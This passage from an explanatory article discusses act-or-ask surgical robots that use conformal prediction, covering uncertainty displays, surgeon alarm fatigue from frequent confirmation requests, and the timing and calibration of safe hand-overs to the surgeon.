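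A better display would show how often surgeons would have been wrong in past cases with the same set. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* describes a lung cancer prototype that shows probabilities alongside its prediction sets. It advises doctors to read an ambiguous set as a sign that the measurements are inconclusive, and to monitor or test further. For the surgeon with two ducts in the set, that means more dissection or another imaging method.

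### Frequent questions and alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly or less carefully to alarms that usually turn out to be unnecessary. An act-or-ask robot could cause it even if its coverage is correct. Suppose the robot makes 20 decisions in an operation, its first choice is right in 95% of them, and it asks the surgeon for help with 30%. The surgeon gets six questions, and on average at most one involves a wrong first choice. In the rest, the surgeon confirms what the robot would have done anyway, and could start approving its choices without checking them carefully.

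A stricter guarantee can let more errors through if the extra questions tire the surgeon. Suppose the robot asks about 90% of its potential errors and the surgeon catches 95% of those, so together they stop 86%. The team then raises the coverage target so that the robot asks about 99%. If the many additional questions reduce the surgeon's catch rate to 80%, together they stop only 79%. These numbers are invented, and no published study appears to have measured how surgeons respond to repeated conformal requests. The concern is realistic, since most of the conformal requests in the kitchen tests by Karli and colleagues were unjustified. Their trained network asked far fewer unnecessary questions, so a better score may prevent more fatigue than a different error level would.

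Nearly half of the confirmations from the check for the critical view of safety were false. Surgeons who noticed this might start to ignore the check, even when it correctly withholds confirmation.

### Time for a safe hand-over

After a request, the surgeon has to look at the scene, understand the problem and take hold of the controls. How much this delay matters depends on what the robot does in the meantime. If it stops before placing a clip and can hold still safely, a slow hand-over only makes the operation longer. If a vessel is bleeding or the robot is in the middle of a cut, waiting can cause harm. If the system produces five outputs a second, as in the rabbit experiments, a surgeon who needs four seconds to take over would miss 20 outputs.

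The request therefore has to come before the surgeon is needed. Most conformal scores describe the current image, so the prediction set may not grow until the surgeon is already needed. The instrument forecasts by Sangalli and colleagues look about a third of a second ahead, which gives far too little warning. A team could instead calibrate a score for whether the surgeon will be needed within, say, the next ten seconds, though predicting further ahead would probably cause more unnecessary requests.

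There is little evidence on how well people decide after a system hands a decision back to them. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, accuracy recovered when the system hid unreliable predictions and told the clinicians so. This supports handing over doubtful cases, but overall accuracy can recover even if the mix of errors changes. The clinicians were also judging hospital cases, not taking over moving instruments. The rabbit experiments had only one unplanned hand-over, with a surgeon already standing by, so they provide little evidence of how much time a surgeon needs to take over.

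A team could measure hand-over times and use the conformal method to set an upper limit on them. If the limit is the longest of 19 hand-overs timed in different operations, the next hand-over has at least a 95% chance of staying within it, provided all 20 are exchangeable. Times from rehearsals would probably give too short a limit, because a surgeon who expects a request is likely to react faster than one who has watched the robot work without trouble for an hour.
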